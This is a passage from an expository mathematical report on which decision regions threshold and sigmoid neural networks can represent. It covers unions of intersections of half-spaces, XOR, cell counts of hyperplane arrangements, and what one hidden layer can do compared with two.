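# Threshold and sigmoid neurons as classifiers: unions of intersections of half-spaces

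## What does a single threshold neuron decide?

A threshold neuron, the oldest model of an artificial neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are the coordinates of a point in the plane, it outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. In three-dimensional space, the boundary is a flat plane. The neuron is therefore a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into two classes.

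A neural network connects many of these units, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. The network's accepted region, the set of inputs on which it outputs 1, can be much more intricate than one side of a line, but its sides are still flat. Every accepted region is a union of intersections of finitely many half-spaces, where a half-space is one side of a flat boundary. A triangle is an intersection of three half-planes, and a pair of separate triangles is a union of two such intersections. No finite threshold network can accept exactly a disc, but a polygon with enough sides can approximate the disc as closely as desired.

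Mathematicians and computer scientists have asked which of these regions a network of a given depth can produce, how many neurons it needs, and how hard it is to find suitable weights from labelled examples. They have asked the same questions about sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping.

### One neuron, one half-space

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the input, w = (w₁, …, wₙ) for the weights and b for the constant, which goes by the name of bias. The neuron outputs 1 if

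w·x + b > 0, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and 0 otherwise. The points that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, and the points where w·x + b is exactly zero form its boundary, a hyperplane: a line in the plane, an ordinary plane in three dimensions, and so on upwards. So a single neuron accepts a half-space, and every half-space is the accepted region of some neuron. (If all the weights are zero there is no boundary, and the neuron gives the same output everywhere.) Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, put the rule in the language of biology: the neuron fires when the incoming signal w·x exceeds the threshold value −b.

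Other names for the unit include step unit, Heaviside unit, linear threshold unit and McCulloch-Pitts neuron. Some authors use outputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which makes no substantive difference. Authors also differ on the output for points exactly on the boundary. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, assign them 0, as this report does, while Kong and colleagues assign them 1.

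The weights set the direction of the boundary. If p and q are two points on it, then w·p and w·q both equal −b, so w·(p − q) = 0 and w is perpendicular to every line in the boundary. It points towards the accepted side, because a step from the boundary in the direction of w makes the sum positive. Changing the bias b slides the boundary parallel to itself, and its distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

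A neuron with w = (3, 4) and b = −12 accepts the points with 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 12. Its boundary is the line through (4, 0) and (0, 3). The length of w is 5, so the line is 12/5 = 2.4 from the origin. At (2, 2) the sum is 6 + 8 − 12 = 2, and the neuron outputs 1. At (1, 1) the sum is −5, and it outputs 0. Dividing the absolute values of these sums by 5 gives the points' distances from the line, 0.4 and 1. Changing b to −24 would keep the line's slope but move it farther from the origin, through (8, 0) and (0, 6).

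Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the neuron's output, because the output depends only on the sign of the sum. For example, 30x₁ + 40x₂ > 120 describes the same half-plane as 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 12. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the two sides of the boundary.

### AND, OR and NOT

Inside a network, a neuron often receives the outputs of other threshold neurons, so its inputs are themselves zeros and ones. It then computes a logical function, and the basic ones need only very plain weights. For k inputs x₁, …, xₖ, each 0 or 1:

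| Function | The neuron outputs 1 if |
|---|---|
| AND (all inputs are 1) | x₁ + … + xₖ − k + 1/2 > 0 |
| OR (at least one input is 1) | x₁ + … + xₖ − 1/2 > 0 |
| NOT (the one input is 0) | −x₁ + 1/2 > 0 |

For AND, the sum on the left is 1/2 when all k inputs are 1 and at most −1/2 if any input is 0. Any constant strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of the 1/2. Replacing k with a smaller whole number m gives a neuron that tests whether at least m of its k inputs are 1, and OR is the case m = 1. Negative weights can express NOT within a longer condition. For example, x₁ − x₂ − 1/2 > 0 holds only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

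The possible inputs are the corners of a k-dimensional cube. The AND neuron fires only at the corner where every coordinate is 1, and the OR neuron fires at every corner except the origin. A neuron with weight 1 on some inputs, −1 on the others, and a suitable bias can separate any chosen corner from the rest.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, drew small nets for OR, AND and "A and not B". Their model could not compute NOT alone, because every neuron had a positive threshold and stayed inactive when nothing excited it. A net could therefore compute a logical expression only if the expression was false whenever all its parts were false. A positive bias removes this restriction, so the NOT neuron in the table is active by default and its input switches it off.

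### Why one neuron cannot compute XOR

The exclusive or, XOR, of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the standard example of a function that no single threshold neuron computes, and the proof takes four inequalities. Suppose some weights w₁, w₂ and bias b did the job. Then each of the four possible inputs imposes a condition:

| Input | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
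| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such neuron exists.

Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and XOR gives equal labels to diagonally opposite corners. The diagonals cross at the centre (1/2, 1/2). A half-plane that contains both ends of a diagonal also contains its midpoint, so if a line separated the two labels, the centre would have to lie on both sides of it, which is impossible.

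A single threshold neuron can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, all except XOR and its negation. The share falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 functions for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

Adding a second neuron makes it possible to compute XOR. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network in which an intermediate neuron computes the AND of the two inputs, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The final neuron has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both original inputs with weight 1 and the AND with weight −2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the final neuron stays off. When only one input is 1, the total is 1, and it fires. The AND acts as a third coordinate that lifts the corner (1, 1) out of the plane of the other three, so a flat boundary in three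 dimensions can separate the two classes.

### Hidden layers and how authors count them

That intermediate neuron is called a hidden neuron. LibreTexts' *The architecture of neural networks* explains that "hidden" means only "not an input or an output". In a layered network, the neurons in the first hidden layer receive the input x, those in each later hidden layer receive the outputs of the previous layer, and the output neuron receives the outputs of the last hidden layer. The XOR network above is not strictly layered, because its output neuron also receives the inputs directly. A strictly layered version needs two hidden neurons, one for the OR of the inputs and one for their AND, and an output neuron that fires when OR − AND − 1/2 > 0.

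A network with one wide enough hidden layer can compute any logical function of k inputs this way. Each corner of the cube where the function is 1 gets its own hidden neuron, which separates that corner from all the others, and the output neuron takes the OR. This requires up to 2ᵏ hidden neurons. The construction works only for inputs made of zeros and ones, and classifying a region of the whole plane or of a higher-dimensional space requires more of a network than labelling corners does.

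There is no agreed way to count layers. Khalife and colleagues call a network with k hidden layers a "(k+1)-layer" network, so "two-layer" means one hidden layer. Rumelhart and colleagues count the input as a layer, so their "two-layer" networks have no hidden neurons. LibreTexts counts both the input and the output, so a network with two hidden layers is a "four-layer network". The textbook chapter *Neural Networks* calls a single neuron a single-layer network because it has one layer of weights.

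Counting hidden layers removes most of the confusion, but some remains because authors also use different kinds of output. Kong and colleagues end their networks with a plain weighted sum instead of a threshold neuron. They build a box in d dimensions from 2d neurons that each test one side of the box, plus one neuron that takes the AND of the results. They count this last neuron as a second hidden layer. If the output is a threshold neuron, the AND neuron can serve as the output, and the same network has one hidden layer.

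Here depth means the number of hidden layers, and the output neuron is a threshold neuron unless stated otherwise. If a network instead outputs a weighted sum that takes only the values 0 and 1, replacing the output with a threshold neuron that subtracts 1/2 from that sum gives a network that accepts the same region at the same depth. Converting a threshold output to a weighted sum can require one extra hidden layer, as the box shows.

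### Early history

McCulloch and Pitts wanted to describe nervous activity in formal logic, so they treated the firing of each neuron as a proposition. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active, that one active inhibitory synapse silences it, and that the structure of the net never changes. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, kept the all-or-nothing unit but gave up the exact wiring diagram. His perceptron was a hypothetical machine in which a retina of sensory units connects at random to association units. Each association unit fires when its excitatory and inhibitory inputs add up to a threshold, and the machine learns by changing how strongly these units drive the responses. Rosenblatt thought symbolic logic poorly suited to a system whose organisation is known only in outline, so he used probability theory. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert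 published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can compute. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, the book showed that networks without hidden units fail on many interesting problems, but also pointed out that enough hidden units can support any mapping from input patterns to outputs. It therefore did not prove that neural networks cannot compute XOR, as people often remember. The field still lacked a learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the one for a single neuron, which always finds a separating boundary when one exists.

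### The sigmoid neuron

The search for such a rule led to a change in the neuron. Rumelhart and colleagues wanted to train hidden units by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. This method can't train threshold neurons because their derivative, as they note, is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. If a threshold neuron's boundary moves a little without crossing one of the examples, every output stays the same and so does the error.

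They therefore used a smooth replacement for the step. A sigmoid neuron outputs s(w·x + b), where

s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This function rises from near 0 for very negative z to near 1 for large positive z, and equals 1/2 at z = 0. Its derivative, s(z)(1 − s(z)), is always positive and is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4. With finite weights the output never reaches 0 or 1, so Rumelhart and colleagues usually trained towards targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

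With w = (3, 4) and b = −12, a sigmoid neuron outputs about 0.88 at (2, 2), where the threshold neuron outputs 1, and about 0.007 at (1, 1), where the threshold neuron outputs 0. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 5 doesn't change the threshold neuron's output anywhere, but it moves the sigmoid neuron's output to about 0.99995 at (2, 2) and roughly a hundred-billionth at (1, 1). On the boundary line, the sigmoid neuron still outputs exactly 1/2. The scale of the weights and bias therefore sets the steepness of a sigmoid neuron. The function s(λz) has slope λ/4 at the boundary, and as λ grows it approaches the step function at every point off the boundary.

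If we label an input 1 when a sigmoid neuron's output exceeds 1/2, the neuron decides the same half-space as the threshold neuron, however steep the sigmoid is. The two differ when they are hidden, because later neurons receive the sigmoid neuron's intermediate values and can add or compare them.

Sigmoid neurons and other units with usable derivatives replaced the threshold neuron in most practical work, but Kong and colleagues report renewed interest in it. They cite quantised networks, which save energy by storing and passing numbers in very few bits. They also cite Hopfield networks, a threshold-based model of memory that has attracted new interest for its links to the attention layers of language models and its part in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

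## Why does a threshold network accept a union of intersections of half-spaces?

An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is called a polyhedron, even if it is unbounded. In the plane, triangles, half-planes and infinite wedges are polyhedra. A union of finitely many polyhedra is called a polyhedral region, and it can have separate parts, dents and holes. For instance, a square with a square hole in its middle is the union of four overlapping rectangles.

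Layered threshold networks accept only polyhedral regions, however many layers they have, and two hidden layers are enough to accept any polyhedral region. Zwietering, Aarts and Wessels (1992) state the result in this form in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons*, although they call a network with two hidden layers a "three-layered perceptron".

### Cells and their codes

Suppose the first hidden layer has m neurons. For each input point, they output a string of m zeros and ones, called the point's code. All the points with the same code form a cell. Each digit records which side of one neuron's boundary the point lies on, so a cell is an intersection of m half-spaces, one for each neuron. A cell is therefore a polyhedron, and it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The cells fill the whole space without overlapping. Shonkwiler's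 *Separating the Vertices of N-Cubes by Hyperplanes* treats the codes as corners of an m-dimensional cube, so the first layer sends every point of a cell to the same corner.

Take three neurons that fire when x > 0, when y > 0 and when 1 − x − y > 0, where (x, y) is a point in the plane. Their boundary lines enclose the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and cut the plane into seven cells:

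| Code | Cell |
|---|---|
| 111 | inside the triangle |
| 011 | across the left side |
| 101 | across the bottom side |
| 110 | across the sloping side |
| 001 | beyond the corner (0, 0) |
| 100 | beyond the corner (1, 0) |
| 010 | beyond the corner (0, 1) |

No point has the eighth code, 000, because it would require x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≥ 1.

Scherzer, Shi and Vu (2026), in *Neural network parametrized level sets for image segmentation*, use a triangle like this one to explain why threshold networks are suited to outlining objects in a picture. Their network averages the outputs of the three neurons. The average is 1 inside the triangle, 2/3 in the three cells that share a side with it, and 1/3 in the three cells that touch it only at a corner. A further neuron with a threshold between 5/6 and 1 picks out the inside of the triangle. A threshold just above 2/3 would also include the triangle's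 sides, where the average is 5/6 because Scherzer and colleagues give each neuron the output 1/2 on its own boundary line.

### Why depth adds no new boundaries

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only the code of the input point. Two points in the same cell have the same code, so every neuron in the second layer gives the same output for both. The third layer then receives the same inputs for both, and so on up to the output. The network therefore gives a single answer throughout each cell, and its accepted region is a union of cells. *Geometric Decomposition of Feed Forward Neural Networks* (Cattell, 2016) proves this by induction on the number of layers. There are finitely many cells and each is a polyhedron, so the accepted region is polyhedral.

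Khalife and colleagues give a formula for the region that a later neuron accepts when its inputs come from k neurons that accept the sets Y₁, …, Yₖ. Each subset S of these inputs has a total, which is the neuron's bias plus the weights of the inputs in S. If the total is positive, the neuron accepts the points that lie in Yᵢ for every i in S and outside Yᵢ for every other i. Its accepted region is the union of these intersections over all subsets with a positive total. For example, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of −5/2, the totals are positive for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, so the neuron accepts the points that lie in Y₁ and in at least one of Y₂ and Y₃.

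So the boundary of the accepted region always lies on the hyperplanes of the first hidden layer. Later layers can merge cells but can't split them, and once a layer gives the same outputs for two cells, every later layer does too. Kong and colleagues attribute this limit to each threshold neuron passing on only one bit.

The argument holds only for strictly layered networks, because a later neuron that also receives the original input can add new boundaries inside the cells. For example, the XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues has such direct connections and a single hidden neuron. Over the whole plane, it accepts the strip 0.5 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 and the half-plane x₁ + x₂ > 2.5. That region has three parallel boundary lines, only one of which comes from the hidden layer. It is still polyhedral, because the hidden neuron's output is constant within each cell, so the output neuron tests a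 single half-plane there.

### Regions that no threshold network accepts

A disc is not a polyhedral region. Suppose a network in the plane has m neurons in its first hidden layer. A line meets a circle in at most two points, so the m boundary lines meet the disc's edge in at most 2m points. Any other point on the edge lies on no boundary line, so a small enough patch around it fits inside a single cell, where the network's output is constant. But part of the patch is inside the disc and part is outside, so the network, whatever its depth, misclassifies a set of positive area. The same argument applies to an ellipse and to the region under a parabola.

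The accepted region must also have finitely many flat sides. As a point moves along a straight line, each first-layer neuron changes its output at most once, so a network with m first-layer neurons changes its answer at most m times. Kong and colleagues prove in this way that the output has at most m + 1 constant pieces along any line segment, at any depth. Ten first-layer neurons allow at most 11 pieces, so at most six separate accepted intervals. A threshold network therefore cannot accept exactly the points on the number line where sin x > 0, because they form infinitely many separate intervals: (0, π), (2π, 3π) and so on in both directions. For the same reason, it cannot accept exactly the black squares of an infinite chessboard.

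Mayoraz states in *On the Complexity of the Class of Regions* that any region outside the polyhedral class would require infinitely many threshold units to accept exactly. This claim does not cover approximation by polygons.

### How many cells there are

A code of m digits has 2ᵐ possible values, but when there are many more neurons than dimensions, most of them never occur. Ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 cells, so ten neurons with two inputs produce at most 56 of the 1,024 possible codes.

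Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, counts the cells by adding the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, and the crossing points cut it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the k-th line adds at most k cells. The plane starts as a single cell, which gives a maximum of

1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m(m + 1)/2,

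or 56 for m = 10.

The same method works in n dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the earlier hyperplanes cut it into pieces, each of which splits one cell. If R(m, n) is the largest possible number of cells for m hyperplanes in n dimensions, then

R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1).

The solution is

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a fixed number of dimensions, this grows only as the n-th power of m, while the number of possible codes doubles with each new neuron:

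| First-layer neurons | Possible codes | Most cells in the plane | Most cells in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 | 166,751 |

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) credits Thomas Zaslavsky with the theorem that an arrangement reaches this maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position. For lines in the plane, this means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Ten lines in general position make 56 cells, while ten parallel lines make only 11 and ten lines through one point make 20. In general position, C(m − 1, n) of the cells are bounded, which is 36 of the 56 for ten lines.

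Stanley counts the open pieces between the hyperplanes, but points on a hyperplane can have codes that no open piece has. On the number line, two neurons that fire when x > 0 and when −x > 0 produce the code 00 only at x = 0. The bound also covers such codes. If we choose one point from each cell and lower every bias by a small enough amount, positive sums at these points stay positive and zero sums become negative. The points keep their codes but no longer lie on any hyperplane, so Stanley's count applies to them.

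The later layers compute a logical function of the code. Functions that differ only on the missing codes, which no point has, produce the same region. In the triangle example, the later neurons can therefore output anything for the code 000. With ten lines in the plane, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ logical functions of the ten digits but at most 2⁵⁶ different unions of cells, so many functions produce the same region.

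### Building any polyhedral region with AND and OR

To construct a network for a given polyhedral region, write the region as a union of polyhedra and each polyhedron as an intersection of half-spaces. The network then follows the description:

1. The first hidden layer has one neuron for each half-space.
2. The second hidden layer has one neuron for each polyhedron, which takes the AND of that polyhedron's half-spaces and gives weight 0 to all the others.
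3. The output neuron takes the OR of the second layer.

The output is 1 exactly when the point satisfies all the conditions for at least one of the polyhedra. Mayoraz cites R. P. Lippmann's 1987 introduction to neural networks for the construction. He also notes that each description of a region as a union of intersections matches a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs.

Every logical function has such a formula, and *Multilayer neural networks*, by Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy, uses this to give a proof in a few lines. The layers after the first compute a logical function of the code, and one hidden layer followed by an OR can compute any such function.

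The proof also shows how to flatten a deep network. A network on the plane with 50 hidden layers and ten neurons in the first accepts a union of at most 56 cells. We can keep the first layer and replace the other 49 with a single layer of one neuron for each accepted cell's code, followed by an OR at the output. A third hidden layer therefore adds no new regions, although, as Zwietering and colleagues point out, extra layers might reduce the total number of neurons.

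One hidden layer is enough to accept any single polyhedron, such as a box, if the output is a threshold neuron. It is also enough for some unions of polyhedra, but not all.

### A region of two triangles

Let A be the triangle from the earlier example, with x > 0, y > 0 and 1 − x − y > 0. Let B be the triangle with x − 2 > 0, y > 0 and 3 − x − y > 0, whose corners are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 1). B is a copy of A that has moved two units to the right. The two triangles have six sides in total, but both bottom sides lie on the line y = 0 and both triangles lie above it, so five half-planes are enough. The whole network has eight neurons:

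| Layer | Neuron | Fires when |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | h₁ | x > 0 |
| | h₂ | y > 0 |
| | h₃ | 1 − x − y > 0 |
| | h₄ | x − 2 > 0 |
| | h₅ | 3 − x − y > 0 |
| Second hidden layer | a | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 5/2 > 0 |
| | b | h₂ + h₄ + h₅ − 5/2 > 0 |
| Output | output | a + b − 1/2 > 0 |

Neuron a fires only inside triangle A, and neuron b only inside triangle B. The outputs at five sample points are:

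| Point | Position | Code h₁h₂h₃h₄h₅ | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | in A | 11101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2.25, 0.25) | in B | 11011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.25) | between the triangles | 11001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, −1) | below A | 10101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | above and to the right of B | 11010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.25, 0.25), for example, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all 1. The sum for neuron a is 3 − 5/2 = 1/2, so a fires. The sum for neuron b is 1 + 0 + 1 − 5/2 = −1/2, so b does not fire. The output neuron's sum is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the network accepts the point.

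Five digits allow 32 codes, and five lines in general position would make 16 cells. These lines make only 14 because x = 0 is parallel to x = 2 and x + y = 1 is parallel to x + y = 3, and each missing crossing removes one cell. The parallel lines also explain many of the missing codes. For example, a point with x > 2 always has x > 0, so h₄ can't be 1 when h₁ is 0. Each triangle is a single cell, so the network accepts two of the 14 cells. Neuron a can have zero weights on h₄ and h₅ because h₄ is 0 and h₅ is 1 everywhere in A.

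### Points on the boundary

A neuron that outputs 0 on its boundary accepts an open half-space, which excludes the boundary, and rejects a closed half-space, which includes it. Later neurons can use either half-space, because they can give the neuron's output a positive or negative weight. The polyhedra in a network's accepted region can therefore include some of their sides and exclude others.

The network above leaves out all the sides of both triangles. At (0, 0.5), on the left side of A, the condition x > 0 fails and the output is 0. To include the sides of A, we can test for points outside it. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ fire when −x > 0, −y > 0 and x + y − 1 > 0, respectively. A neuron that fires when 1/2 − g₁ − g₂ − g₃ > 0 fires only if none of these three fires, so it accepts the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1 with its sides. To include only the sloping side, we can use the condition h₁ +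 h₂ − g₃ − 3/2 > 0.

Intersections of closed half-spaces can also be very thin. The conditions x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 together describe the line x = 0, and adding y ≥ 0 and −y ≥ 0 leaves only the point (0, 0). A threshold network can therefore accept a line segment or a single point exactly. In the full theorem, the accepted regions are the finite unions of finite intersections of open or closed half-spaces. Zwietering and colleagues get the same class of regions, although their neurons output 1 on the boundary instead of 0.

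Brightwell and colleagues avoid these details by requiring the network to be correct only almost everywhere. The boundaries of a finite network have measure zero, which in the plane means zero area, so errors on them don't count. A triangle with its sides is then treated as the same region as the triangle without them, and a single point is treated as the empty set. This makes no practical difference for inputs from a continuous distribution, which fall on a boundary with probability zero. It can matter when the inputs are whole numbers, such as pixel positions, because a boundary may pass exactly through many of them.

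### Networks that output a weighted sum

In the two-triangle network, neurons a and b never fire together because the triangles don't overlap, so the sum a + b is 1 on the region and 0 elsewhere, even without a threshold at the output. Other weights give other functions. For example, 5a − 2b is 5 on A, −2 on B and 0 elsewhere.

Khalife and colleagues study networks that output a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant, so they compute a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. They prove that networks with two hidden layers represent exactly the piecewise constant functions, and that more hidden layers don't let them represent any others. One hidden layer is enough for all of these functions on the number line, where boundaries are single points, but not in two or more dimensions.

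A function is piecewise constant in this sense if finitely many polyhedra cover the space, fit together along common faces, and the function is constant on the relative interior of each one. The relative interior of a polyhedron is what remains after removing its faces, such as a triangle without its sides or a segment without its endpoints. The sides and corners of a triangle also count as polyhedra, so the function can have one value inside the triangle, another along a side and a third at a corner.

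That these networks compute only piecewise constant functions follows from the argument about cells. For the converse, the construction has to get the values on the sides and corners right as well. As shown above, one second-layer neuron can accept a closed triangle T. In the same way, another can accept a side with its endpoints, and another a single corner. The function that is 1 strictly inside the triangle and 0 elsewhere is then

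T − (the three sides) + (the three corners),

where each name stands for the output of the corresponding neuron. Inside the triangle, only T fires and the sum is 1. On a side, away from the corners, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. At a corner, two sides meet and the sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The same inclusion and exclusion of faces works in any number of dimensions. The final weighted sum multiplies each piece by its required value and adds the results.

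Once there are two hidden layers, networks with a weighted-sum output and networks with a threshold output compute the same 0/1-valued functions. Replacing a weighted sum with a threshold never requires extra depth. Conversely, we can treat the output neuron of a threshold-output network as a third hidden layer, and the theorem then gives a weighted-sum network with only two hidden layers.

With one hidden layer the two conventions differ, and Khalife and colleagues use the unit square to prove that one layer is not enough for a weighted sum. With a threshold output, one layer is enough for the square, as for any box. Without the threshold, adding the outputs of the four neurons that test the square's sides and subtracting 3 gives 1 inside the square and 0 just across a side, but −1 beyond a corner, where two tests fail. Other weights or additional neurons can't fix this, because crossing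 the boundary line of a first-layer neuron changes the weighted sum by the same amount everywhere along the line, except where it meets other such lines. If the sum jumps from 0 to 1 across one side of the square, it must also jump by 1 across the continuation of that side beyond the corners, where the required function is 0 on both sides.

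## Which regions can one hidden layer produce exactly?

A network with one hidden layer can form a decision region in several separate pieces. In *Formation of disconnected decision regions with a single hidden layer*, Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz (1989) report earlier claims that such networks form only convex regions, or at most regions in one piece, and refute both with examples. Lippmann's 1987 introduction to neural networks had given a recipe that used one hidden layer for a single convex region and two for any polyhedral region, which made it easy to conclude, wrongly, that one hidden layer could do no more.

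The claims don't account for everything the output neuron can do. An AND of the hidden neurons, as in Lippmann's recipe, always gives a convex region, but the output neuron can also compute an OR. If the hidden neurons test x > 0 and y > 0, their OR accepts three quarters of the plane, which is not a convex region. Other weights can produce regions made of separate pieces.

### Two triangles without a second hidden layer

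The network for the triangles A and B in the previous section does not need its second hidden layer. We can keep the five neurons of the first and let the output neuron fire when

h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅ > 4.5.

As before, the five neurons fire when x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1, x > 2 and x + y < 3, in that order. The sum on the left takes these values:

| Position | x + y < 1 | 1 ≤ x + y < 3 | x + y ≥ 3 |
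|---|---|---|---|
| y > 0, x ≤ 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| y > 0, 0 < x ≤ 2 | 5 (triangle A) | 4 | 3 |
| y > 0, x > 2 | no such point | 5 (triangle B) | 4 |
| y ≤ 0, x ≤ 0 | 2 | no such point | no such point |
| y ≤ 0, 0 < x ≤ 2 | 3 | 2 | no such point |
| y ≤ 0, x > 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The table covers every point of the plane, including those on the boundary lines. The sum is 5 inside the two triangles and at most 4 everywhere else, so the network accepts exactly A and B, using six neurons instead of eight.

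The solution works only because no point satisfies all five conditions. Such a point would have the code 11111 and a sum of 6, so the network would accept it. Any other weights that made the network accept A and B and reject the gap between the triangles would also make it accept 11111. The codes of A and B, 11101 and 11011, add up digit by digit to 22112, and so do 11111 and the gap's code, 11001. The sums for A and B therefore have the same total as the sums for the other two codes, whatever the weights. If A and B are both above the threshold, the other two cannot both be below it.

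Huang and Lippmann, in *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, published a similar hand-made network for two separate regions, and pictures of ten more complicated shapes. Lippmann thus corrected the earlier picture himself. The examples suggested to them that one hidden layer might form regions of any shape, although they knew of no proof. They also noted that each hidden neuron affects the sum throughout a half-plane, so a small error in the slope of one line might slightly enlarge one accepted piece and wipe out another.

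They then used gradient descent to train sigmoid networks with one or two hidden layers on nine of the shapes. Error rates and training times did not differ significantly between the two depths, and networks of both depths often needed more than 100,000 steps. For two of the nine shapes, however, the networks with one hidden layer had not separated the pieces after 250,000 steps, while those with two had.

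### Nested convex sets

A more general result explains why the two triangles need only one hidden layer. They are what remains of the large triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) after we remove its middle part, where x + y ≥ 1 and x ≤ 2. Both the large triangle and the middle part are convex. Shonkwiler proved that one hidden layer can produce any region made by starting with a polyhedron, removing a polyhedron inside it, putting back a smaller one inside that, and so on for any finite number of steps. Mayoraz reports that Zwietering and colleagues found the same condition independently.

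In *A Constructive algorithm to solve "convex recursive deletion" (CoRD) classification problems*, Cabrelli, Molter and Shonkwiler give explicit weights. Each hidden neuron fires when the point lies beyond one side of one of the nested polyhedra. The method sets the neurons' output weights one polyhedron at a time, from the innermost outwards. A neuron's output weight is positive if the area just outside its polyhedron belongs to the region and negative otherwise, and it is large enough to outweigh all the earlier neurons combined. Weights of size 2, 4, 8 and so on always work, but smaller ones often do too.

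For a square with a square hole, let i be the number of the hole's sides that the point lies beyond, and let o be the same number for the outer square. The output neuron fires when

2i − 8o − 1 > 0.

In the hole, i and o are both 0 and the left side is −1. In the ring, i is at least 1 and o is 0, so the left side is at least 1. Outside the outer square, o is at least 1, and the −8 cancels anything the four inner neurons can contribute. One hidden layer of eight neurons is therefore enough for a region with a hole.

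The same trick shows that if one hidden layer can produce a region, it can also produce the part of that region inside any polyhedron. For each side of the polyhedron, we add a neuron that fires beyond that side and give it a large negative output weight. Reversing the signs of the output weights and the threshold gives the region's complement, and a small shift of the threshold removes any ties. But one hidden layer can't always produce the union of two regions, even when it can produce each of them separately.

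### Why opposite quadrants are impossible

Cowan and Gibson (1990), in *On the decision regions of multilayer perceptrons*, constructed regions that two hidden layers can produce but one cannot. The simplest is the pair of opposite quadrants where x and y are both positive or both negative (xy > 0). Each quadrant alone needs only two hidden neurons.

Suppose that a network with one hidden layer, of any width, accepts exactly these two quadrants. Let p be a point in the first quadrant and q a point in the fourth. Then −p is in the third quadrant and −q in the second, so the network must accept p and −p and reject q and −q. Because the hidden neurons have only finitely many boundaries, we can choose p and q so that neither lies on a boundary through the origin, and all four points are so close to the origin that no other boundary separates any of them from it.

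A hidden neuron whose boundary misses the origin now gives the same output at all four points. One whose boundary passes through the origin fires at exactly one of p and −p, and at exactly one of q and −q. In both cases the neuron fires equally often on the two pairs. If S(x) is the output neuron's sum at the point x, including its bias, it follows that

S(p) + S(−p) = S(q) + S(−q).

But the left side must be positive, because the network accepts p and −p, and the right side must be zero or negative. This is a contradiction, and adding more hidden neurons does not help.

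The argument also gives a lower bound on the error. Let q be p rotated by 90 degrees about the origin. The points p, q, −p and −q form a square, and the network misclassifies at least one of them. Such squares fill a small disc around the origin, so the network misclassifies at least a quarter of the disc's area. The disc can be tiny if some boundaries pass close to the origin, so the bound does not rule out good approximations, which the section on sigmoid neurons covers.

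One hidden layer can still compute XOR, which only specifies labels at the four corners of a square. A typical XOR network, such as the one in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), accepts a diagonal strip of the plane rather than two quadrants, and this strip gives the right labels at the corners. More generally, one hidden layer can fit any labels on any finite set of points. Huang and Lippmann cite a proof from a 1965 book by Nils Nilsson, which uses at most M − 1 parallel hyperplanes to separate M points. The hyperplanes separate the points into an ordered sequence, and output weights that alternate between positive and negative can switch the network's output wherever the label changes.

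### Four obstructions

The proof for the quadrants works because every possible hidden neuron fires equally often on the accepted and the rejected points. Brightwell and colleagues list three configurations known from earlier work that lead to this balance, and add a fourth. They define the configurations using the essential lines, which are those that contain part of the region's boundary, and the cells that these lines form. In more than two dimensions, hyperplanes replace the lines.

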